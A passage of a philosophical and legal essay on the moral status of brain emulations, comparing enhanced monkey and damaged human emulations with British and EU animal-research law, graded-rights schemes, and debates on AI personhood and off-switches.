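In *Human-Animal Chimeras* (2007), DeGrazia regards great apes as borderline persons, since they have some self-awareness and foresight but less than typical human adults. Someone who fears that human cells could turn a laboratory animal into a borderline person should therefore also worry about unaltered apes in laboratories. If it would be wrong to create such a being and experiment on it, it is hard to defend experimenting on apes.

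This lets engineers judge some of the versions between the ordinary monkey and the enhanced one without deciding exactly where personhood starts. If a version remembers, plans and recognises itself about as well as a chimpanzee, it should have at least the protection that a chimpanzee deserves. Britain no longer licenses experiments on great apes, so a British laboratory would struggle to justify experimenting on their equal. Farahany raised a milder form of the question in 2018, when she asked whether an enhanced laboratory mouse should be treated like an ordinary one, which researchers can kill after an experiment, or like research chimpanzees, which are allowed to retire (Hamilton, 2018).

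An enhanced emulation could plan as well as a chimpanzee but understand other minds only as well as a macaque. Comparing it with a living species would not show what we owe it, because no living species has that mix of abilities.

### McMahan's chimpanzee

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan imagined a case very like the enhanced monkey. A newborn chimpanzee receives genetic therapy that makes its brain develop much further than usual, and it grows up with human-level abilities. Later, brain damage leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee.

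McMahan uses the story to test the idea that how fortunate an individual is depends on what is normal for its species. By that standard, the injured chimpanzee has suffered no misfortune, because it can still do everything chimpanzees normally do. That is very hard to believe, since it has lost most of what it had, just as a person with the same injury would have.

Suppose the enhanced monkey objects to an experiment, and the laboratory responds by restoring the file it saved before the enhancement. This would destroy the individual who objected, along with everything it had learned and planned, even if the laboratory said it had merely returned a monkey to its natural state. If rights protect the enhanced monkey at all, they have to protect it against this.

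The monkey left afterwards feels and understands no more than any other macaque, so it has the same claim to pain relief. If the laboratory has kept the enhanced file, there may also be a case for restoring the monkey's lost abilities, similar to the damaged adult's claim to repair. An ordinary monkey that never had those abilities has lost nothing. Two monkeys with identical minds can therefore have different claims to future help, although tormenting either would be equally wrong.

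### Does the enhanced monkey gain rights, and from whom?

If the enhanced monkey really understands what it says, it should have rights. It probably meets every criterion for rights except human origin and fidelity to a source brain, and neither is a reason to give its refusal of an experiment less weight than the same refusal by the reduced human. It need not have every right people have. A right to vote would raise the familiar problem that emulations could be copied to gain extra votes, and a monkey that reasons like a four-year-old would need a guardian.

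A macaque emulation enhanced with language would also need things that few people ask for. Macaques live in groups and spend much of their social life grooming, and adding language wouldn't necessarily remove those needs. A guardian who treated the enhanced monkey like a human might give it books but not the company and grooming it needs, leaving it desperately lonely.

Some of the mixed monkey's rights would bind everybody, so a stranger who obtained a copy of the file would have as strong a duty not to torture it as the laboratory that made it. The duty to provide computing power, company and an honest account of where it came from falls first on the makers, because they chose to create a being that needed them. Since companies fail, the makers should have to set aside money for its upkeep before they run it, and the state should take over if the money runs out. The person whose scan supplied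 its language areas seems to have no such duty to provide for it, provided the laboratory used the scan without involving that person in the project. But the laboratory should have asked that person first, because consent to the use of brain data in speech research does not obviously cover copying the donor's speech areas into a monkey emulation.

### Is enhancement a benefit, a wrong or a duty?

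Enhancement can benefit an emulated monkey only if that monkey already exists. If engineers edit the file before its first run, they create an enhanced monkey but don't benefit an existing one. If they enhance a monkey that is already running, the question is whether the change is good for that monkey, and McMahan's idea of time-relative interests offers a way to think about it.

In the invented figures used for the newborn, the ordinary monkey had 6 units of good in its future and a connection of 0.5 to that future, so its present interest in living was 3. Suppose an enhanced life would contain 40 units. The monkey's interest in having that life would be greater than 3 only if its connection to it were above 0.075 (3 ÷ 40). An abrupt change that left a connection of 0.05 would give an interest of 2, so the monkey would have more reason to stay as it was. A gradual change over years, in which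 it kept its memories and companions, might leave a connection of 0.2 and an interest of 8.

The 40 units are the most doubtful part. The enhanced monkey would understand that it was a captive and an experiment. It might have no equals to talk to, and its old companions might bore it or fear it. Creating a companion of its own kind would mean repeating the procedure and its failures. In a bad laboratory, an enhanced life could easily contain less good than an ordinary macaque's, or more bad than good.

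Some writers think enhancing animals could nevertheless be right, or even required. Sarah Chan argues in *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009) that reasons for enhancing humans can also apply to animals. George Dvorsky goes further in *All Together Now* (2008). He borrows a thought experiment from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it. Dvorsky supposes that they don't know their species either, and thinks they would want other animals raised to human levels of intelligence.

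Someone choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might well prefer a good macaque life, with food, allies and young, to an uncertain life as the first of a new kind. The thought experiment also assumes that the chooser thinks like a person, which biases it towards what persons value.

A general duty to enhance is therefore hard to establish. Keepers can help a macaque more safely by giving it space, company and freedom from pain than by enhancing it. Engineers attempting enhancement would also probably create failed versions, which counts further against a duty.

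Whether enhancement is wrong depends largely on what the makers intend and what they can guarantee. Creating an enhanced monkey as a better test subject is wrong for Streiffer's reason. It might be permissible to make one slowly, with money set aside for it, companions, an independent guardian and a promise never to reverse the change against its will. The laboratory would still have to explain why it wanted a talking monkey.

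## How graded rules could be written and how they could be abused

Guardians, stored files and permission before a first run would protect an emulation reliably only if the law required them. Legislators could start from British and European Union law, which already grades the protection of laboratory animals by species, age and how much a procedure hurts. They could also draw on legal scholars' proposals for giving a being some rights but not all. Graded rules are harder to write for software, because an owner can change an emulation until a weaker rule applies to it.

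### Graded protection in British and EU law

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers all living vertebrates except humans, and all living cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, but the age at which coverage starts varies. A mammal, bird or reptile is covered once two-thirds of its gestation or incubation has passed, and a fish or frog once it can feed itself. The act does not cover cephalopod embryos. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* extended the act to all living cephalopods, but also removed some foetuses from it by moving the starting point for mammals, birds and reptiles from halfway to two-thirds.

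Under the act, researchers need a licence for any procedure that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a vet's needle. Officials classify each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery" (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), then weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit. A procedure on a very young foetus also needs a licence if the animal will live on and is likely to suffer later. But the act doesn't count killing an animal by an approved method as a regulated procedure, so a similar law for emulations would leave painless deletion almost unrestricted.

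Ministers could not extend the act to emulations without a new law from Parliament. They may add more invertebrates by order, but the act defines an invertebrate as an animal. It also treats an animal as alive only until its circulation stops for good or its brain is destroyed. An emulation has no circulation, and the scan that produced it has already destroyed the original brain.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) has a similar structure but adds a limit on suffering. Its preamble calls for a ban on procedures that cause severe, long-lasting suffering that can't be relieved, regardless of their benefit. Member states can lift this ban through a safeguard clause, according to a European Parliament summary.

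The directive is strictest about great apes. Its *Provisions on the use of certain animals in procedures* bar researchers from using them, but a safeguard clause in the *Final provisions* lets a government provisionally allow such research if it is essential for preserving the species or for responding to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease, and only if no other species would do. The preamble singles out great apes because they are our closest relatives and have the most advanced social and behavioural skills. A chimpanzee has both the kinship and the skills, but in the test cases the enhanced monkey has the skills without the kinship, and the damaged adult comes from a human but has lost many of the skills.

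Both laws classify an animal by its species, as Kagan would with his half a dozen levels. This works fairly well for living animals, since one adult macaque is much like another. But engineers could turn a single macaque scan into one program that talks and another that barely responds, so a law for emulations would have to consider each program individually.

### A score, a bundle and a single right

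Steven Wise, the lawyer who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, proposed basing animals' rights on a score for "practical autonomy", according to Salon's review of his book *Drawing the Line* (2002). An animal has practical autonomy if it can want something, can act intentionally to get it, and knows that it is the one wanting and acting. Wise's scale ran from 0, for a machine that only responds to stimuli, to 1, for full autonomy. He thought any animal above 0.70 should be a legal person with at least some rights. Honeybees scored 0.59 and dogs 0.68, while elephants, parrots, dolphins, orangutans, gorillas and bonobos scored above 0.70. He thought the animals above that threshold should not be captured, confined, killed or made to suffer. The Wilson Quarterly's review, *Drawing the Line*, calls these protections "dignity rights".

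Wise's numbers look more precise than they are. Dogs fell short partly because scientists had seldom studied their intelligence formally, so their score of 0.68 reflects both a judgement about dogs and a lack of evidence. It therefore repeats the confusion of "probably not" with "partly". Wise also assessed his four-year-old son, who passed by a smaller margin than one might expect. At the age of one the boy might have scored below an adult parrot, yet nobody would have taken away his rights. Wise agreed in principle that the capacity to suffer was a good basis for rights, but he chose autonomy because he thought common-law judges ignored suffering when deciding who had basic rights.

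Researchers could study an emulation far more thoroughly than a dog, by running the same saved file through a thousand tests. Better measurement would also help an owner who wanted to keep an emulation below the legal cut-off, so if the law applied from a score of 0.70, a company could aim for 0.69.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate legal positions, rather than the usual single status held by any being with legal rights or duties. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, describes this cluster as a spectrum from full to partial personhood. Passive legal personhood consists of protections, which a being can have without doing anything. Active legal personhood involves legal acts, such as making a contract or managing property. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki compares a purely passive legal person to an infant or someone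 in a coma. He argues that only an AI whose existence has ultimate value could have that status, and that an AI without such value could hold legal claims only while administering a project that humans had defined.

This bundle is a useful tool for drafting laws. The newborn and the damaged adult could be passive legal persons, and the enhanced monkey could also have some active powers. But a legislature can't use the bundle to determine who has ultimate value, and legislators could choose its contents for quite different reasons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a flexible set of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, especially to solve practical problems of governance. That may suit a software agent that trades and signs contracts. The damaged adult causes hardly any practical problems for anyone else, so a legislature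 that thought only about governance might never protect it.

Tomasz Pietrzykowski, a Polish legal theorist, proposes a category between persons and things. His "non-personal subjects of law" would have one right, to have their interests considered by anyone whose decisions affect them. Under such a law, somebody could ask a court to overturn a decision to delete the ordinary monkey if the laboratory had never considered the monkey's interests. But a laboratory that had considered them carefully could still go ahead with the deletion.

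### An illustrative set of rules

A legislature could combine these ideas in many ways. The following scheme is an invented example in which each level keeps the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | What triggers it | Protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a realistic possibility of feeling | public register, limits on pain, a period of storage before deletion |
| 2 | memory, foresight and self-recognition like a great ape's | company, no harmful experiments except in emergencies |
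| 3 | awareness of its own life over time, which it has, once had, would grow into or could gain by repair | no deletion, no harmful use for others' benefit, repair or development where possible |
| 4 | understanding proposals and making plans | refusal of experiments, property, some contracts |

The enhanced monkey would reach level 4. The newborn would start at level 3 and move up as it learned to understand proposals. The damaged adult would also be at level 3 if engineers could use the stored scan to repair it. The ordinary monkey would be at level 1, or perhaps level 2, since the evidence that macaques think about themselves is weaker than the evidence that great apes do.

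The fragment is harder to classify. It would reach level 1 if it contained parts that a serious theory links to feeling, such as a simulated brainstem. But if the laboratory had scanned the donor's whole brain, engineers could also "repair" the fragment by adding everything it lacked, so the third trigger would give it the same protection as the damaged adult. To prevent this, the rule would have to count a change as repair only if it continued an existing mental life. A fragment without memory has almost nothing to continue, whereas the damaged adult has old memories, language and a temperament.

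These results are close to what many people would probably want, but that is weak support for the scheme, because anyone inventing the triggers could adjust them until each emulation ended up at the right level. Real cases that nobody had in mind when writing the triggers would be a better test.

Legislators must also decide who bears the burden of proof. The laboratory has the files and can pay for tests, so once a guardian has produced some evidence that an emulation has a capacity, it seems fair to make the laboratory show that it doesn't. This could work well for memory or planning. For consciousness, the laboratory would almost always lose, because nobody can prove that a detailed emulation feels nothing while the main theories disagree. Legislators would do better to choose openly which emulations to presume sentient, for instance any emulation of a whole vertebrate brain. They could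 also demand stronger evidence for moving an emulation down a level than for moving it up. A court can later reverse a mistaken promotion, though it may have hindered some research by then, but it can't restore an emulation deleted after a mistaken demotion.

Each significant change to an emulation would require a new assessment. The EU directive's preamble calls for every laboratory monkey, dog and cat to have a personal history file from birth, and an emulation could have a similar file recording its versions, copies, pauses and edits. A committee couldn't review a hundred software changes a day, so automatic tests of memory, planning and distress would have to identify the significant ones.

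Finally, each emulation at level 2 or above would have a guardian from outside the laboratory, and one guardian could represent a group of emulations at level 1. The guardian would need access to the history file and the power to order a pause, forbid a deletion and go to court. The owner should pay into a fund for the guardian before the first run, because a guardian who depended on monthly payments from the owner would be less independent.

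### Editing an emulation until it loses its rights

Suppose a company owns the file of an enhanced monkey emulation that can plan 30 days ahead. The law gives rights to any emulation that can plan at least seven days ahead, and requires a new assessment only after an edit that reduces an ability by more than 10%. The company wants to test a painful drug on the monkey, and the monkey refuses.

Each night, an engineer shortens how far ahead the monkey can plan by 10%, starting from 30 days. After 13 edits it can still plan 7.6 days ahead, but after 14 only about 6.9 (30 × 0.9¹⁴). No edit was large enough to require an assessment, but in two weeks the company has turned a being that could refuse the experiment into one it can legally use.

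British law already deals with a similar trick. Under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, procedures that are each too mild to need a licence need one if together they may cause enough harm. Assessors of emulations could likewise compare each version with the best earlier version instead of the previous day's. The company would then have to declare what it was doing by the second edit, which brings the total reduction to 19%.

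Declaring the edits wouldn't be enough if the company could still benefit from them. Rights cost an owner money by ruling out profitable uses, so a sharp threshold rewards an owner who edits an emulation to fall below it. A sliding scale doesn't remove this incentive. If full rights cost the owner 100 and disappear at a single threshold, an edit is profitable only if it crosses that threshold. If they disappear in ten steps that each save the owner 10, the total reward is the same, and even a small reduction in the emulation's abilities is profitable. To remove the incentive, legislators have to ensure that reducing an emulation's abilities doesn't reduce its protection.

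### Present, past, restorable or original capacity

Whether an owner can profit from such edits depends on which capacity the law counts. Here are four possibilities, applied to the monkey after the fourteenth edit and to the damaged adult, who is treated here as a new individual rather than as the donor.

| Capacity that counts | Edited monkey | Damaged adult | Easiest way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
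| Present | no rights | no rights | edit the running emulation |
| Highest past | rights | no rights | edit the file before its first run |
| Restorable | rights while the earlier file survives | rights while the scan survives | destroy the earlier file or scan |
| The source brain's | no rights | rights | start from an animal's brain |

A rule based on present capacity has the advantage of treating identical minds identically. But it is the only one of the four rules under which the company gains just by editing the running monkey emulation.

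Counting an emulation's highest past capacity fixes this. People with dementia keep their rights in a similar way, and no one has to decide whether the loss was deliberate. But the rule doesn't help the damaged adult, which never worked properly. The law would also have to treat restoring a pre-enhancement file as a deletion. Otherwise, the company could claim that the restored macaque was a new individual with no past abilities.

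A rule that counts restorable capacity covers the damaged adult but makes its rights depend on a file that its owner can erase. It would help to ban erasing such files, or to require courts to assume that any file an owner destroys would have made repair possible. Courts sometimes make a similar assumption against a party who destroys evidence. The restorable-capacity rule also needs the limit that kept the fragment off level 3. Otherwise, a general technique for adding language would give every ordinary monkey rights.

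A rule based on the source brain's capacity would be very hard to evade by altering a running emulation, because nobody can change what the source brain was capable of. But it has the same faults as a rule based on human origin, since it would protect a simulated slice of visual cortex and not the enhanced monkey.

It seems best to base protection on the higher of past capacity and restorable capacity, as in level 3 of the illustrative scheme. This prevents the company from profiting from its 14 edits. If a company removes foresight from a human scan before the first run, the rule also protects the resulting emulation, as long as the original scan survives or the company has wrongly erased it. The rule would allow some reductions in capacity for the emulation's own sake. If the enhanced monkey were tormented by its memories and wanted engineers to dull them, its guardian could agree. The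 monkey would keep its rights, so its owner would have little to gain from pressing it to ask.

This still leaves emulations designed to be limited from the start. A company could enhance an emulated macaque just enough to plan six days ahead. The monkey would have lost no abilities, and no earlier saved version of it would have had more. Legislators could still regulate the creation of such emulations, as they could with infants designed never to grow up, but they would need a reason other than a loss to the monkey.

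### The blind chicken problem

The philosopher Paul Thompson discusses a similar difficulty in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008). Hens in crowded sheds become stressed and injure one another, but a strain of chickens blind from birth seems to mind crowding less. Farmers who care only about reducing suffering, and who don't intend to give hens more room, should apparently switch to blind ones. Most people find this repugnant, but it is hard to explain why it is wrong, since the blind hen never had sight to lose and may have a better life than a sighted hen in the same shed.

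Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* includes a principle of "refinement", which requires laboratories to adapt breeding, housing and care to minimise pain and distress. The owner of an emulated monkey that suffers from being alone could claim that deleting its capacity for loneliness was a refinement.

Yet the same act prevents the most extreme version of this move for living animals. When officials decide whether a procedure might hurt an animal, they must disregard anaesthetics, decerebration (cutting off or destroying the higher parts of the brain) and anything else that makes the animal unable to feel. Doing any of these things to a protected animal for research is itself a regulated procedure. A laboratory therefore can't escape the licensing system by first making a monkey insentient. Legislators could copy this rule for emulations almost word for word, although it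 would only require review of the edit, not forbid it.

Whether such an edit is wrong depends on what else it removes along with the suffering. Giving an emulation a virtual painkiller during a test removes something bad and leaves the rest of its life alone. Removing loneliness from the ordinary monkey, which already exists, probably also takes away much of its pleasure in grooming and company, and the owner could have given it a companion instead. Removing all experience from a running emulation is worse, because it ends the life of whoever was there, even if the virtual body keeps walking.

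An emulation designed without feeling from the start is different, because no one ever loses anything. We might still learn something from Thompson's repugnance about an owner who would rather alter the animal than improve its cage. But an owner's contempt for animals is a weak reason to forbid a program that feels nothing, especially if it replaces living animals that do feel.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to apply this approach to artificial intelligence generally. In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026), he proposes building systems with as little potential for consciousness as possible. Engineers could remove the features that popular theories associate with consciousness, make a design more like a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input, or break up any experience the system might have. He thinks AI developers could then have only human welfare to consider.

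This idea is more promising for chatbots than for brain emulations. An emulation has to reproduce the causal processes inside the brain, so a lookup table that gave the same responses would not be an emulation. Removing every feature that a theory links to consciousness could also remove much of what a neuroscientist wanted to study. Someone who applied Hoel's methods to an emulation that was already running and already felt something might be destroying a mind to avoid having duties to it.

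### Chomanski's doubts about regulators

Even well-written rules need enforcement, and Chomanski argues that institutions for protecting the vulnerable often fail. The US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars think officials enforce it too weakly. Nobody has agreed on a good way to measure whether review boards protect research subjects. Several studies of child protection found that neither mandatory reporting nor official investigations improved children's wellbeing. Chomanski also worries that companies would capture any agency that licensed the making of emulations, because the licences would be valuable.

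Some of this evidence is weak. A review board may do good that nobody has measured, and investigators mostly visit families who are already in trouble, so it is hard to know how the children would have fared without a visit. But his suspicion of people who police their own employers is reasonable. In Britain, each laboratory's licence names someone to oversee the animals' welfare. If that person is worried about an animal, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires them to tell the researcher in charge of it. They may also tell a government inspector, but they don't have to.

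Chomanski suggests protecting human-like emulations through competition. Emulations that earned money could hire protection agencies and leave the ones that served them badly, or they could become citizens of whichever country treated them best and pay taxes there. The enhanced monkey might manage this with help, but the newborn and the damaged adult could not. A company could also keep even a capable emulation from earning anything.

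Chomanski admits that animal-like emulations can't shop for protection, so he proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a financial reason to look for abused emulations and expose the abuse. A statute could also authorise the lawsuit without anyone having to prove that the emulation was a legal person, which would remove an obstacle that defeated the cases brought for chimpanzees and elephants in American courts.

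Damages would have to be high to deter mistreatment. Suppose mistreating an emulation saves a company $100,000 and one case in ten leads to a successful lawsuit. The company profits on average unless damages reach $1 million. The chance of detection might be far lower than one in ten for a program on a private computer, so lawsuits would work much better alongside a public register and a history file that outsiders could inspect.

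Chomanski notes that these lawsuits create a perverse incentive, since people who profit from exposing abuse have a financial interest in abuse taking place. He suggests that companies insuring laboratories against such claims might limit the problem. He also fears a race to the bottom, in which countries attract research by narrowing their definition of abuse. This second problem seems harder, because a laboratory could move its emulations abroad by sending files, without the crates and permits it would need to move monkeys.

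The law could use both lawsuits and regulators. The guardian in the illustrative scheme could sue, and a private group could sue if the guardian did nothing. The law could also let the group keep only its costs and a fixed reward, with any remaining damages going into a fund for the emulation's care. This would weaken the group's incentive to hope for terrible abuse.

### The slippery slope to a "rights monster"

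Granting rights to software could also be a mistake for humans. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argue against legal personhood for AI. They distinguish natural personhood, which humans have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which the law gives companies because it is useful. In their view, natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for natural personhood.

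Their slippery-slope argument mostly concerns juristic personhood. A company can own property, sue and spend money on elections. Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent could run alone, which would in practice give the agent the powers that companies have accumulated over centuries. AI systems can also argue eloquently for more rights and are easy to mistake for people. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel adds that AI systems with the right to vote could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. He and Aguirre conclude that almost any rights for AI could lead to humans losing control.

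The part about consciousness applies only partly to emulations. Hoel and Aguirre base their doubts on the architecture of current neural networks and on the way AI systems operate in swarms. A good emulation of a healthy adult would copy the architecture of a brain that everyone agrees is conscious, and it could have a single, continuing life. Unless software can't be conscious at all, such an emulation might well meet their standard for natural personhood. An emulation of a damaged adult would have more trouble meeting it, because its experience may not be coherent over time. But so would a living patient with the same losses, and nobody proposes to remove that patient's rights.

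Copying is as serious a problem for emulations as for any other software. The online essay *3. Uploading* suggests that an uploaded person and all their copies should share one vote and one set of human rights. Sharing a vote is sensible, and it would make copying useless as a way to win elections. Sharing the other rights is much less sensible. If a company tortures one of a hundred copies, that copy's claim against being tortured is as strong as if it were the only one.

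Some rights are also much more likely than others to lead to further rights. Hoel and Aguirre themselves divide rights into powers, such as voting and owning property, and protections, such as those against torture. Someone with a power can use it to gain more powers, which is roughly what companies have done. A macaque can't use a protection against pain in this way. Britain has had laws against cruelty to animals for about two centuries, and its animals still have no political powers. Campaigners can still seek more rights for an emulation, but legislators can refuse them, as judges have refused the Nonhuman Rights Project. In the illustrative scheme, only level 4 includes powers, so the slippery-slope objection applies most strongly to giving the enhanced monkey everything an adult has and hardly at all to protecting the damaged adult.

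A right to life would prevent an owner from deleting an emulation, so Hoel's claim that rights inherently mean a loss of control is true in one sense. But it might still be possible to stop a dangerous emulation. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, examine how American law balances one person's rights against other people's safety. They argue that even an AI system with a natural person's rights could lawfully have a mandatory off-switch, if turning it off stored its state and someone reviewed the decision regularly. A switch that permanently deleted the system would be much harder to justify.

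An off-switch of this kind would suit emulations especially well, because a paused emulation doesn't experience time passing. But a company that couldn't edit the enhanced monkey below the threshold could abuse the switch by declaring the monkey dangerous, pausing it, and repeatedly postponing the review. The guardian would therefore need the right to demand a hearing by a fixed date, and the company should have to produce evidence of danger other than the monkey's refusal to be experimented on.
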